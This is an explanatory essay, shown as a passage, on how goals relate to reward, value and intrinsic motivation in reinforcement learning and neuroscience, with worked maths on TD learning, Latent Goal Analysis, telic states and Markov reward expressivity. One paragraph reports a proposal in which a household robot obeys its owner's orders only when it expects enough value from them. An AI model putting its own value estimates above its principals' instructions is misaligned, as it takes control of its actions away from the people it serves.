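# How Goals Relate to Reward, Value and Intrinsic Motivation

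## What do reward, value and goal mean?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists explain purposeful behaviour by appealing to goals or to reward. If the explanation is a goal, an animal crosses a field because it wants to reach the water on the far side. If the explanation is reward, the animal crosses because crossing has led to drinking before, and drinking strengthened whatever the animal had just done. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error, expresses the idea of reward in exact equations, which neuroscientists have borrowed to describe learning in brains. There is no generally agreed equation for a goal. Researchers still disagree about how the two ideas fit together, partly because of how they use the words.

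A thirsty monkey sits beside a spout. Now and then a tone sounds, and a second later juice comes out. At first the monkey ignores the tone, but after some repetitions it licks the spout as soon as the tone begins. In reinforcement learning terms, the monkey is the *agent*, licking is an *action*, and silence, tone and juice are *states* of the environment. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, such as "lick when the tone sounds, otherwise rest". *Reward* is a number that the agent receives at one moment, such as 1 when juice reaches its tongue and 0 the rest of the time. *Value* is the total reward that the agent can expect from a state or action onward. The tone doesn't quench thirst, so its reward is 0, but its value is high because juice usually comes next. Value also depends on the policy, so the tone would have a value of 0 for a monkey that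 never licked.

Neuroscientists often use "reward" for the juice itself, an object in the world, but in the equations it is a number, which Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, prefers to call a reward signal. Barto also treats the agent in the equations as only the part of the animal that learns from reward, so the tongue, the stomach and the circuits that turn juice into a number all belong to the agent's environment. The same juice can therefore produce a large number in a thirsty monkey and a small one in a monkey that has just drunk, with no change in how the monkey learns.

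### Discounting and value

Rewards come at different times, so an agent that is to collect a lot of reward needs some way of adding them up. The usual way counts later reward for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the sum, which has the name *return*, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $t$ numbers the time steps, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no fixed end, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84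 if it needs seventeen. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at the next step.

Value is the return that the agent can expect:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $\pi$ is a policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

Two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors may behave quite differently. Suppose an agent in a short corridor gets a reward of 1 on entering the last cell and nothing anywhere else. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the best policy, the cell next to the end has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81, so an agent that always steps towards higher value takes the shortest route. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the cell next to the end has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either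 direction. With $\gamma$ at 1, an agent in the middle of the corridor has no reason to prefer either direction either, because it can always step away from the reward, turn round and collect it later for the same value.

### Learning from prediction errors

The monkey does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning, a widely used method, relies on a simple property of the return: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the estimates are right, the value of the present state should equal, on average, the reward that comes now plus the discounted value of the next state. Any gap between the two is a *reward prediction error*:

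$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error is $\delta_t$ (delta). The last term, $V(s_t)$, is what the agent expected a moment ago, and the other two are what it has received plus what it expects now. The agent then corrects its old estimate by part of the error:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

The arrow means "becomes", and $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. The agent makes a correction at every step, so it can learn before the episode ends.

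The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Let the state be the tone, let a reward of 1 follow it, and let nothing of interest happen after the juice, so that the next state has a value of 0. The error is then just the reward minus the value of the tone. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a monkey that has never heard the tone before, four trials go like this:

| Trial | Value of tone before | Reward | Error | Value of tone after |
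|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Each rewarded trial halves the gap between the tone's value and the reward. After $n$ of these trials the value is $1 - 0.5^n$, so it approaches 1 as the error approaches 0. The third drop of juice is the same reward as the first; only the monkey's expectation has changed. On the fourth trial the experimenter leaves the juice out. The monkey receives a reward of 0, the same as when nothing happens, but it expected 0.875, so the error is negative and the value of the tone falls by half. If the experimenter had left the juice out on the first trial, the error would have been 0 and the monkey would have learned nothing.

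In this one-step case the method coincides with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an older model of how animals learn that one stimulus predicts another. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* likewise defines the prediction error as received reward minus predicted reward. The extra term in the temporal-difference error, $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, matters when the tone begins. If tones come rarely and at random, the silence before one has a value near 0. When a tone starts after the third trial, no juice has arrived yet, but the monkey's expectation jumps from about 0 to 0.875, which produces a positive error of about $0.875\gamma$. Over the trials, the error therefore moves from the juice to the tone. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes much the same pattern in monkeys, in midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons fire more for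 unexpected juice, then for the cue that predicts it, and less than usual when expected juice fails to come.

### Three senses of "goal"

None of these equations contains a goal, but one could still say that the monkey has one, in any of three senses. The goal may be a *target state* that the monkey tries to bring about, here juice in the mouth. It may be a *measure of success*, or *objective*, by which somebody scores the monkey's behaviour, such as the amount of juice per hour. The monkey need not know about this measure. Or the goal may be *to maximise reward*, whatever produces it.

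*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014), a robotics paper, defines a goal in the target sense as "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent, in a given situation, desires to achieve by its own action. "Equivalence set" means that many different states would do equally well. If the goal is to have a sandwich, the temperature of the room makes no difference. A wish for a sunny day is not a goal, because the agent can't bring it about by its own action. Rolf and Asada also exclude improvement and optimisation, and give increasing reward as an example. "More" specifies no value to reach, so an agent that only wants more reward could never achieve it and, by this definition, has no goal.

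The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes the opposite view to Rolf and Asada, who refuse to call reward maximisation a goal. His *reward hypothesis*, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that all of what people mean by goals and purposes can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward.

Barto has an example that helps here, though he uses it to contrast two kinds of search. Somebody looking for a particular web site will recognise it on arrival and stop. Somebody looking for the best-tasting wine can never be sure of having found it, and in principle must go on until no wine is left to taste. The web site is a target state, and the wine calls for maximising. (To maximise, for Barto, is to engage in a certain process of search. It does not follow that the agent ever finds the best option, and in large problems it hardly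 ever does.)

But each search can be redescribed in the other's terms. If the person gets a reward of 1 for reaching the web site and 0 for everything else, and future rewards are discounted, then maximising reward is the same as reaching the site as soon as possible. Likewise, a drinker who settles for any wine above a certain standard has turned an endless search into one with a target. So two writers who disagree about whether all goals are reward maximisation may agree about everything the agent does and differ only over what to call a "goal". Murphy similarly says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to state exactly what goals must be like for it to hold.

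Choosing a definition does not settle every disagreement. We still need mathematics to determine whether a suitable reward exists for every goal. We also need to know what goes on inside the monkey to tell whether it represents juice in the mouth as something to bring about, or licks only because licking has been rewarded.

### Internal, extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The word "intrinsic" causes similar confusion. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, complain that researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning sometimes use it to mean "internal", which describes where a reward arises rather than what kind of reward it is. Following the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, they call motivation *extrinsic* when someone acts to achieve an outcome separable from the activity, and *intrinsic* when someone acts for the satisfaction of the activity itself.

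One illustration is a child who does homework thoroughly. If the child works to avoid being punished by the parents, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child works in the belief that it will lead to a dream job, the motivation is internal because nobody else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the job is a separable outcome. The motivation is intrinsic only if the child does the mathematics for fun, as another child might play a video game. These reasons can mix, since a child may enjoy the problems and also want the grade.

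The monkey's juice reward, like the dream job, is both internal and extrinsic. It is internal because the reward signal arises in the monkey's own nervous system, and extrinsic because the signal depends on getting fluid, an outcome separable from the licking. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the search for food or water as a typical motivation that is not intrinsic. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* reports a similar distinction by the researcher Gianluca Baldassarre. In his view, extrinsic motivation depends on needs that the brain detects in the body, while intrinsic motivation depends on changes in skill and knowledge that the brain detects in itself.

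Barto goes further and holds that every reward signal arises inside the organism, even the one that follows a pat on the head. If he is right, "internal" describes all of an animal's reward signals, so it cannot distinguish the intrinsic ones.

It is less clear how sharp the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is. Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that a definition based on separable outcomes may be circular. They prefer a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, under which a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information is about. A reward for surprise meets this criterion because an agent can compute surprise from a prediction and an observation without knowing whether its sensors measure light or heat. A reward for water does not, because the agent must be built to treat one particular signal as water. Barto doubts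 that a clean line exists, since curiosity also helped animals survive, and he sees a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic reward. The terms are still useful for cases as far apart as thirst and curiosity, but play-fighting, which a young animal enjoys now and benefits from later, is harder to classify.

### Two directions of explanation

With "goal" in the target sense, the relation between goals and reward can run in either of two directions.

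Reward may determine goals. Rolf and Asada propose that a goal describes a desire that a reward or value system has already fixed, rather than creating one. The monkey's goal of reaching the spout would then be a compact description of where value is high. If so, when what brings reward changes, the monkey's goals should shift afterwards, as it updates its estimates of value.

The influence may instead run from goals to reward. Murphy describes agents that start with a goal and compute their reward from it. The reward is 1 when the present state matches the goal and 0 when it does not. If brains work like this, giving an animal or a person a new goal should change the reward signal for the same event, even if the body's needs have not changed. The two directions are compatible. Juice could give the monkey the goal of reaching the spout, and reaching it could then become rewarding before any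 juice came.

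## Are goals summaries of reward and value?

Rolf and Asada view goals as descriptions of reward and value. To support this view, they present a method for extracting goals from a reward function, which is a rule that gives the reward for each action in each situation, and prove that the method works for practically any reward. The proof is correct, but it supports their view less than it seems to, because one reward can yield several different goals and achieving an extracted goal is sometimes a poor way to get reward.

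### Goals as descriptions of desire

Rolf and Asada start by asking how an agent without goals could acquire any. Engineers usually write a robot's goals by hand. To form its own, the robot needs a way to tell which states are worth achieving. A teacher could point them out, but then the goals would come from outside. The statistics of what the robot sees don't help either, because how common a state is doesn't show whether it is wanted. That leaves reward, the simplest signal that carries any information about what is good for the agent. From this they draw their first proposition, that goals only describe desires and do not determine them.

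This argument works by elimination and concerns only where goals originally come from. Even if every goal begins as a description of reward, an agent that has formed a goal might still find new things rewarding because of it. The proposition rules this out, but the argument gives no reason for doing so.

The second proposition is that an agent cannot learn goals in isolation. An action achieves a goal through its effect, so the agent has to detect that effect and compare it with the goal. A robot trying to touch a cup must know where the cup is and where its hand has ended up, both in the same coordinates, such as points in a camera image. Rolf and Asada call this ability *self-detection*, even when the effect doesn't involve the body. For example, someone whose goal is to have a sandwich needs a way to tell whether there is now a sandwich.

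The pairing helps the robot correct its errors. From a low reward alone, the robot learns only that its reach was poor. If it can also compare the hand with the cup, it learns that the hand is too far to the left and can correct its next attempt. A short follow-up, *Latent Goal Analysis for Dimension Reduction in Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives this as the reason for turning reward problems into control problems, in which an agent tries to produce a specified outcome and the error has a direction as well as a size.

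According to the third proposition, a system can have only one active goal at a time, and the context determines which. "System" here means a part of the agent, so a person can pursue a short-term and a long-term goal at once if different systems handle them. Because the active goal depends on context, the agent also needs *goal-detection*, a way to use what it senses inside or outside the body to determine which goal it should pursue now.

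### Latent Goal Analysis

Rolf and Asada put these ideas into equations for a task with a single step. The world presents a context $c$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and it receives a reward $r(c,a)$. In reaching, the context might be the position of a cup and the action a set of joint angles. Let $h(c)$ be the goal that the agent detects in the context, and $f(a)$ the outcome of its action, in the same coordinates. The reward then has the form

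$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

The first term is minus the squared distance between goal and outcome, so it is 0 when they coincide and falls as they move apart. The other two terms are remainders. One, $e_a$, depends only on the action and might represent the effort of a movement. The other, $e_c$, depends only on the context. It accounts for some situations being better than others whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

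An engineer who already has the goals can use this equation to compute rewards. Latent Goal Analysis runs it backwards: the agent starts from the rewards and looks for goals and outcomes that would explain them. ("Latent" means that the agent never observes these goals and outcomes but infers them.)

It begins by describing the context and the action with lists of numbers, $\psi_c$ and $\psi_a$, which might contain coordinates along with their squares and products. It then fits the reward with a quadratic expression:

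$$r = \psi_c^\top K_{cc}\,\psi_c + 2\,\psi_c^\top K_{ca}\,\psi_a + \psi_a^\top K_{aa}\,\psi_a$$

Each $K$ is a matrix, or table, of coefficients. $K_{cc}$ describes the effect of the context alone, $K_{aa}$ the effect of the action alone, and $K_{ca}$ their interaction. With enough powers and products in the lists, this expression can approximate any continuous reward function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy.

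Now let the goal be $h(c) = H\psi_c$ and the outcome $f(a) = M\psi_a$, where $H$ and $M$ are matrices that the agent has still to find. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert H\psi_c - M\psi_a\rVert^2 = -\psi_c^\top H^\top H\,\psi_c + 2\,\psi_c^\top H^\top M\,\psi_a - \psi_a^\top M^\top M\,\psi_a$$

Only the middle term contains both context and action, so it has to account for the whole interaction, which means that $H^\top M$ must equal $K_{ca}$. The remainders take care of everything else. Their coefficient matrices are

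$$R_c = K_{cc} + H^\top H \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_a = K_{aa} + M^\top M$$

Since it is always possible to write a matrix as a product of two others, suitable $H$ and $M$ exist for every $K_{ca}$. That completes the proof that any such reward can take the form of a goal, an outcome and two remainders. (There is a misprint in the original. In the matrix that sets out this expansion, the last block contains $M^\top H$ where it should contain $M^\top M$. The formulas for the remainders are correct.)

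To choose among the possible products, Rolf and Asada use singular value decomposition, $K_{ca} = USV^\top$, a standard technique that breaks a matrix into components and ranks them by strength. Each component pairs one pattern in the context with one pattern in the action, and its singular value, a number in $S$, measures how strongly the pair affects the reward. The agent keeps only the few strongest components, which define a low-dimensional space where both goals and outcomes have a position.

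Their exact positions are not yet determined, because many choices of $H$ and $M$ give the same product. Rolf and Asada choose the pair that minimizes the remainders, measured by $\lVert R_c\rVert + \lVert R_a\rVert$, because they think the distance between goal and outcome should explain as much of the reward as possible. They know of no formula for the minimum, so they search for it numerically.

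The agent can apply the same steps to $Q(c,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in context $c$, instead of $r(c,a)$. The algebra does not change, because both functions give one number for each pair of context and action. Decomposing value could give the monkey a goal even for a single step towards the spout. However, the monkey must have learned the values beforehand, and Rolf and Asada leave learning them to other methods.

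### One reward, several goals

Take a very simple reward, $r = 2ca$, where the context and the action are single numbers. The reward is positive when they have the same sign, and it grows with the size of either. It can be written as

$$2ca = -(c - a)^2 + c^2 + a^2$$

so that the goal is $c$, the outcome is $a$, and the agent achieves its goal by choosing $a = c$. But it is also true that

$$2ca = -\left(2c - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2 + 4c^2 + \tfrac{a^2}{4}$$

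and now the agent achieves its goal by choosing $a = 4c$. Both equations are exact for every context and every action. An agent could receive this reward all its life without the reward settling which goal it has.

Rolf and Asada acknowledge that there are infinitely many solutions, and they prefer small remainders in order to pick one. In this example, that preference places the goal at $a = c$. The remainders have coefficients of 1 and 1 when the goal is $c$, which add up to 2, and coefficients of 4 and 1/4 when the goal is $2c$, which add up to 4.25.

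However, aiming for $c$ is a mistake. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the agent can choose any action from −1 to 1. The reward then equals $a$, so the best action is 1, which earns a reward of 1. An agent that perfectly achieves the goal of 0.5 earns only 0.5. The goal leaves out the remainder $a^2$, which favours large actions. The agent would do better if it also took the remainder into account, but then the goal would no longer summarise what is worth doing.

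The result also depends on the units. Suppose we record the same actions in units half the size, so that $b = 2a$. The reward is now $cb$, and the goal with the smallest remainders is $b = c$. When $c$ is 0.5, the goal moves from $a = 0.5$ to $a = 0.25$, even though the agent's available actions and their rewards are unchanged.

None of this happens if the reward depends on the distance from a target. With $r = -(c-a)^2$, both remainders can be zero, and they are zero only if the goal is at $a = c$, which is also the best action. Changing the units makes no difference. With $2ca$, by contrast, increasing the size of $a$ always increases the reward, as long as $a$ has the same sign as $c$. Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal excludes the desire for more, yet their method produces a target for a reward of this kind.

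The proof shows that every continuous reward function can be written with a goal in it, but not that the goal reflects what the reward favours. Nor does reward alone determine the goal, because the choice of units and the preference for small remainders also affect it. The more modest claim that goals can summarise reward still holds when the reward has a peak, the peak moves with the context, and the remainders are small. Touching a cup would meet these conditions, but collecting as much juice as possible would not.

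### News articles and a robot arm

Rolf and Asada tried the method on two tasks. The first used a log of visits to Yahoo's front page in October 2011, which recorded the one news item featured on each visit and whether the visitor clicked on it. They used only the first day of the log, which had 1,607,525 events. The context was a list of 116 yes-or-no facts about the visitor, the action was the choice among 49 news items, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

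Rolf and Asada could not run their recommender on the live page, so they counted the recorded clicks on articles that the method would also have chosen and divided by the number expected from random choice. With five or more components, Latent Goal Analysis scored above 2.25 times chance, and its score rose above 2.3 with more components. Bilinear regression, the usual method in this field, needed at least eight components to get above 2.15 and hardly improved after that. Like Latent Goal Analysis, it places visitors and articles in a common space, but it multiplies their coordinates instead of measuring the distance between them. The product has no maximum, so no article can be a perfect match, and Rolf and Asada conclude that this space contains no goals.

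The method is clearly useful for compressing a reward function, but it is less clear whether its success has much to do with goals. With no components, and therefore no goals, it scored 2.06 times chance, because the remainder for the action reflects how popular each article is with everybody. (Once there was at least one component, the method did equally well without the remainder.) Some of the success also comes from the quadratic fit. When Rolf and Asada shortened the list of facts about visitors by a standard technique that ignores reward, and then fitted a quadratic expression, they again beat bilinear regression by a wide margin, though they did not beat Latent Goal Analysis. The goals might be topics that interest a visitor, but nobody could check whether they made sense, because Yahoo had removed the meaning of the visitor data and the content of the articles.

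The second experiment is more informative because its goals can be checked against the world. A simulated robot arm with three joints moved in a flat scene containing an object. Its reward came from *saliency*, a measure of how much part of an image stands out from its surroundings, and not from reaching. After each movement, a program computed the saliency of the image, averaged it over areas as wide as the robot's field of view, and used the highest average as the reward. The hand and the object both stood out, but a view with the two close together scored higher than a view of either alone.

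The robot had to explain these rewards in terms of a goal and an outcome. While learning, it also practised *goal babbling*, which means it tried to achieve whatever goal it currently detected, with some random variation, and learned from the results which joint angles lead to which outcome. Rolf and Asada ran five trials of a million samples each, and then tested how well one could recover the true positions of hand and object from the robot's internal numbers. Their error measure is 0 for perfect recovery and about 1 for none.

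For the hand, the error settled near 0.2. Rolf and Asada take this to mean that the internal outcome explains 80% of the variance in the hand's position, but their error is a ratio of standard deviations. Squaring it before subtracting it from 1 gives about 96%. For the object, the error fell to about 0.05, so the internal goal explained more than 99% of the variance. When Rolf and Asada removed the random variation from the robot's movements, its hand touched the object in every case. It touched near objects with the inner part of the hand and distant ones with the outer part, so it had not needed to choose a single point on the hand.

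Thus an agent can start with a reward defined without reference to reaching and learn an internal goal that represents an object, an internal outcome that represents its own hand, and movements that bring the two together. But the robot had a lot of help. Its context already contained the coordinates of the hand and the object, along with two numbers of pure noise, so it did not have to find either one in the image. The method still had to pick out the object's position from the other entries, which became harder as the robot improved, because the hand was then usually near the object. Rolf and Asada also gave goals and outcomes two dimensions, the right number for positions on a flat surface, and added a term to the learning rule that shifts the explanation of reward away from the remainders and towards the goal.

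The reward also suited the method, which works for rewards with a peak that moves with the context. This one was highest when hand and object were together. The experiment shows that goals can arise from reward in this way, but Rolf and Asada did not train the same arm directly on the reward, without goals, for comparison, so how much the robot gained from having goals is unknown.

### Value as a selector of goals

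In *What if*, a later paper on robot ethics, Rolf and Crook also put value before goals, but they suggest that an agent could extend its value estimates to states it has never experienced and adopt a promising one as its goal. A household robot with no tasks left might predict that a cake would please its owner, and decide to bake one. The robot would also treat an order from its owner as a candidate goal, and adopt it only if it expected enough value from it, perhaps including some value for obedience. Such goals go beyond a summary of past reward because they depend on guesses, which may be wrong, about rewards the agent has yet to receive.

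Rolf and Crook also separate *intentional* goals, which the agent itself represents, from *teleological* goals, which an observer ascribes to the agent to explain its behaviour. The distinction matters for the idea of goals as summaries, because anyone who knows a very simple animal's rewards could use Latent Goal Analysis to derive a goal from them, whether or not the animal represents one. In the arm experiment the goal was intentional, since the robot used it to choose its movements. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, similarly distinguishes goals that an agent represents and that drive its behaviour from mere functions, which are purposes the behaviour serves without the agent representing them.

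There is some evidence that animals do represent outcomes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for a food pellet and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one of the two, say the pellets. Afterwards the animal can use both the lever and the chain, but neither produces anything. It now presses the lever less. It has had no chance to learn that pressing has become less rewarding, so it must be relying on a link from the lever to pellets and on the pellets' current, lower value.

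Mannella and colleagues use "goal" to mean the representation of an outcome that the animal has currently chosen because of its motivational value. In their hypothesis, the amygdala supplies the value of things like food, and the hippocampus supplies the value of novelty. The prefrontal cortex represents the possible outcomes, and the nucleus accumbens combines the different sources of value and uses the total to select among these outcomes. If this is right, value determines which outcome becomes the goal, as Rolf and Asada would expect. But the representation of the pellet is not a summary of value, because it persists while the pellet's value falls.

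Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, argues that pleasure can teach us what to pursue without itself being the goal. He treats pleasure as an internal reward with two functions. It attaches value to a state that the agent has reached, so that the agent can compare that state with others, and it marks an outcome, perhaps an accidental one, as something to aim for in future. For example, a person who happens to taste a good fruit may want the fruit from then on. In Castelfranchi's view, only a true hedonist acts for the sake of the pleasure itself.

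This is close to Rolf and Asada's position, since the reward signal comes first and the goal arises from it. But Castelfranchi does not think every goal has its own reward. Turning off the light can be an important goal even though doing so gives no particular pleasure. He holds that some value is felt, as with hunger or the anticipation of something pleasant, and the rest is calculated from how the goal is expected to help or hinder other goals. A person can defend a calculated value with reasons, such as those for taking the train instead of the car. On his account, explaining why someone wants something may therefore require going through a chain of other goals before reaching a reward.

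### Goals that define the states

In all these accounts, the agent already has a description of its situation, and reward or value is added to it. In the arm experiment, Rolf and Asada supplied that description by deciding that the robot's context should contain the positions of hand and object. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that for people and animals the goal supplies this description. Somebody who wants to cross a busy road needs to attend to the crossing and the signal, while somebody who wants a taxi on the same road needs to attend to the types of vehicles and whether they are free. On this view, no single correct list of states exists before the agent has a goal.

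The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that only particular things are real, and that people group them under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For someone who wants a drink of water, several objects count as cups because any of them would do, and they don't need to be similar in any deeper way.

To make this exact, Amir and colleagues define an experience as a finite sequence of observations and actions. An *experience distribution* gives the probability of each possible experience. If the environment is fixed, each policy produces one such distribution. Following Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal $g$ as a preference over these distributions, where $A \succeq_g B$ means that distribution $A$ is at least as desirable as $B$. This is broader than a target, because a preference can rank any number of possibilities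 from worst to best. If each of two distributions is at least as desirable as the other, they are equivalent, written $A \sim_g B$. All distributions equivalent to one another form a *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Two earlier papers, *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) and *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), contain the same definitions.

Their main illustration is a walk to the park, with six possible routes. For a person who only wants to get to the park, all six are equally good and make up one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, it matters whether a route passes a favourite café, so the same routes fall into two telic states, those that pass the café and those that do not.

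The definition is too strict to apply to real agents as it stands, because it treats two policies as different if one reaches the goal with a probability of 0.500 and the other with 0.501. To avoid this, Amir and colleagues let the agent ignore differences up to some threshold. But then the equivalent distributions no longer form separate groups. If the threshold is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 is equivalent to 0.58 and 0.58 is equivalent to 0.66, but 0.50 is not equivalent to 0.66. Sorting probabilities into fixed intervals would restore the separate groups, but it would sometimes put two almost identical probabilities in different groups.

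*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews experiments that support the general idea. In one, monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their direction of movement, depending on a cue. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded differently in the two tasks, even though the dots were the same. In another, people in a brain scanner thought about using various objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful an object was for that purpose, not just which object it was. These findings show that a goal affects how the brain represents a situation, but they do not show that goals come before reward, because the experimenters set the goals in both experiments.

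A defender of reward could accept everything about telic states, because a reward function also ranks experience distributions by the total reward expected from each, and that ranking divides them into telic states. Amir and colleagues themselves count maximising expected reward as one possible goal. The two sides disagree about where the ranking comes from, and about the mathematical question of whether every ranking can be derived from some reward function.

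Amir and colleagues object that value cannot explain which goals an agent chooses if the agent's goals determine what has value. They propose that an agent should choose its goal partly by the telic states that the goal creates. A good set of states is *telic-controllable*, meaning that the agent can get from its usual policy to any of the states through a series of limited changes in policy. By this standard, checkmate is a poor goal at the start of a chess game, because a player can't yet see how to reach it. Developing the pieces and controlling the centre is a better goal.

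But controllability alone would favour an agent that wants nothing. Such an agent finds all experiences equally good, so it has only one telic state and is always in it. Amir and colleagues therefore balance controllability against how finely the states divide up experience. This requires a reason to want finer divisions, and they admit that their approach still needs a standard for what makes a set of states desirable. They answer that some properties of a set of states are useful for any goal. Even if that is true, a property that is useful for every goal gives a thirsty monkey no reason to prefer juice to an empty spout.

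Molinaro and Collins are less troubled by the circle. They treat choosing a goal as a decision based on value, accept that this makes the theory somewhat circular, and suggest that the circularity may even help explain habits and addiction. The circle is not illogical if the influence takes time. The values an agent learned yesterday can determine its goal today, and that goal can change what it learns to value by tomorrow. But the loop has to start somewhere, most obviously with a reward that depends on no earlier goal, such as the one a newborn animal gets from milk.

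## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Someone who thinks that reward comes first can accept that goals rank experiences from worse to better, as long as some reward function produces each ranking. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward, implies that such a function always exists. Whether it does depends on what the reward can take into account. A reward that can depend on everything that has happened so far can express any goal that meets four conditions, which economists have long used to define rational preference. For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step of experience, the goal must also meet a fifth condition, which some ordinary goals violate.

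The reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express, is separate from a later hypothesis about the abilities an agent acquires by pursuing a reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. In one of its examples, a squirrel's reward is relief from hunger, and to get much of it the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff about the hiding places so that nobody steals them. Sutton is a co-author, and a footnote in the paper warns readers not to confuse the two hypotheses. Either could be true without the other. For example, hunger might produce all of a squirrel's abilities even if some human goals matched no reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objects to the reliance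 on a single number, which bears on both hypotheses.

### Two lamps and two levers

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the reward hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, must choose a reward function that gets a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

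Their main example has two states and two actions, and the goal is to act differently in the two states. Suppose a red lamp and a green lamp light up in turn, starting with red, and a monkey presses the left or right lever each time. The monkey's choices don't affect the lamps. Its goal is to use one lever for red and the other for green, and it doesn't matter which is which. We can name each of the four policies by the lever for red followed by the lever for green, which gives LL, LR, RL and RR. Only LR and RL achieve the goal.

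If the monkey presses lever $a$ at red and lever $b$ at green, the value of its policy is

$$V = \frac{r(\text{red},a) + \gamma\, r(\text{green},b)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is a sum of two terms, one for each lamp, and neither depends on what the monkey does at the other lamp. It follows that

$$V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. But the goal requires both policies on the left to have a higher value than both policies on the right, which would make the left side larger. No choice of rewards can do this.

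Abel and colleagues show in an appendix that the problem remains even if the monkey's actions affect which lamp comes next. Under a Markov reward, an agent can always improve a suboptimal policy by changing its action in a single state. Any such change to LR produces LL or RR, so if LR were worse than RL, one of these bad policies would be at least as good as LR. If LR and RL were both optimal, each lever would be an optimal choice at each lamp, and the bad policies would be optimal too. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that must "always move in the same direction", whichever direction it picks, if the reward depends only on its position and latest move.

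The difficulty arises only because the goal accepts two policies but rejects mixtures of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any single policy that always chooses the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. For LR, a reward of 1 for left at red and for right at green is enough. But they think a task should be a ranking of all policies, because an agent in a complicated environment seldom finds the best one, and the reward then has to favour the better of two imperfect policies.

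Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets were expressible. (Random sets of policies are a poor sample of the goals that anyone has, so these fractions tell us little about people.)

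Alice can at least find out whether her task can be expressed as a reward. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it, so requiring one policy to beat another imposes a linear inequality on the rewards. A standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. However, the answer depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

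### Rewards with memory

The monkey's goal is easy to express if the reward can depend on the past. For example, the monkey could get a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different lever from last time, and 0 otherwise. It would then earn 1 at every step after the first under LR or RL, for a value of 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and nothing under LL or RR.

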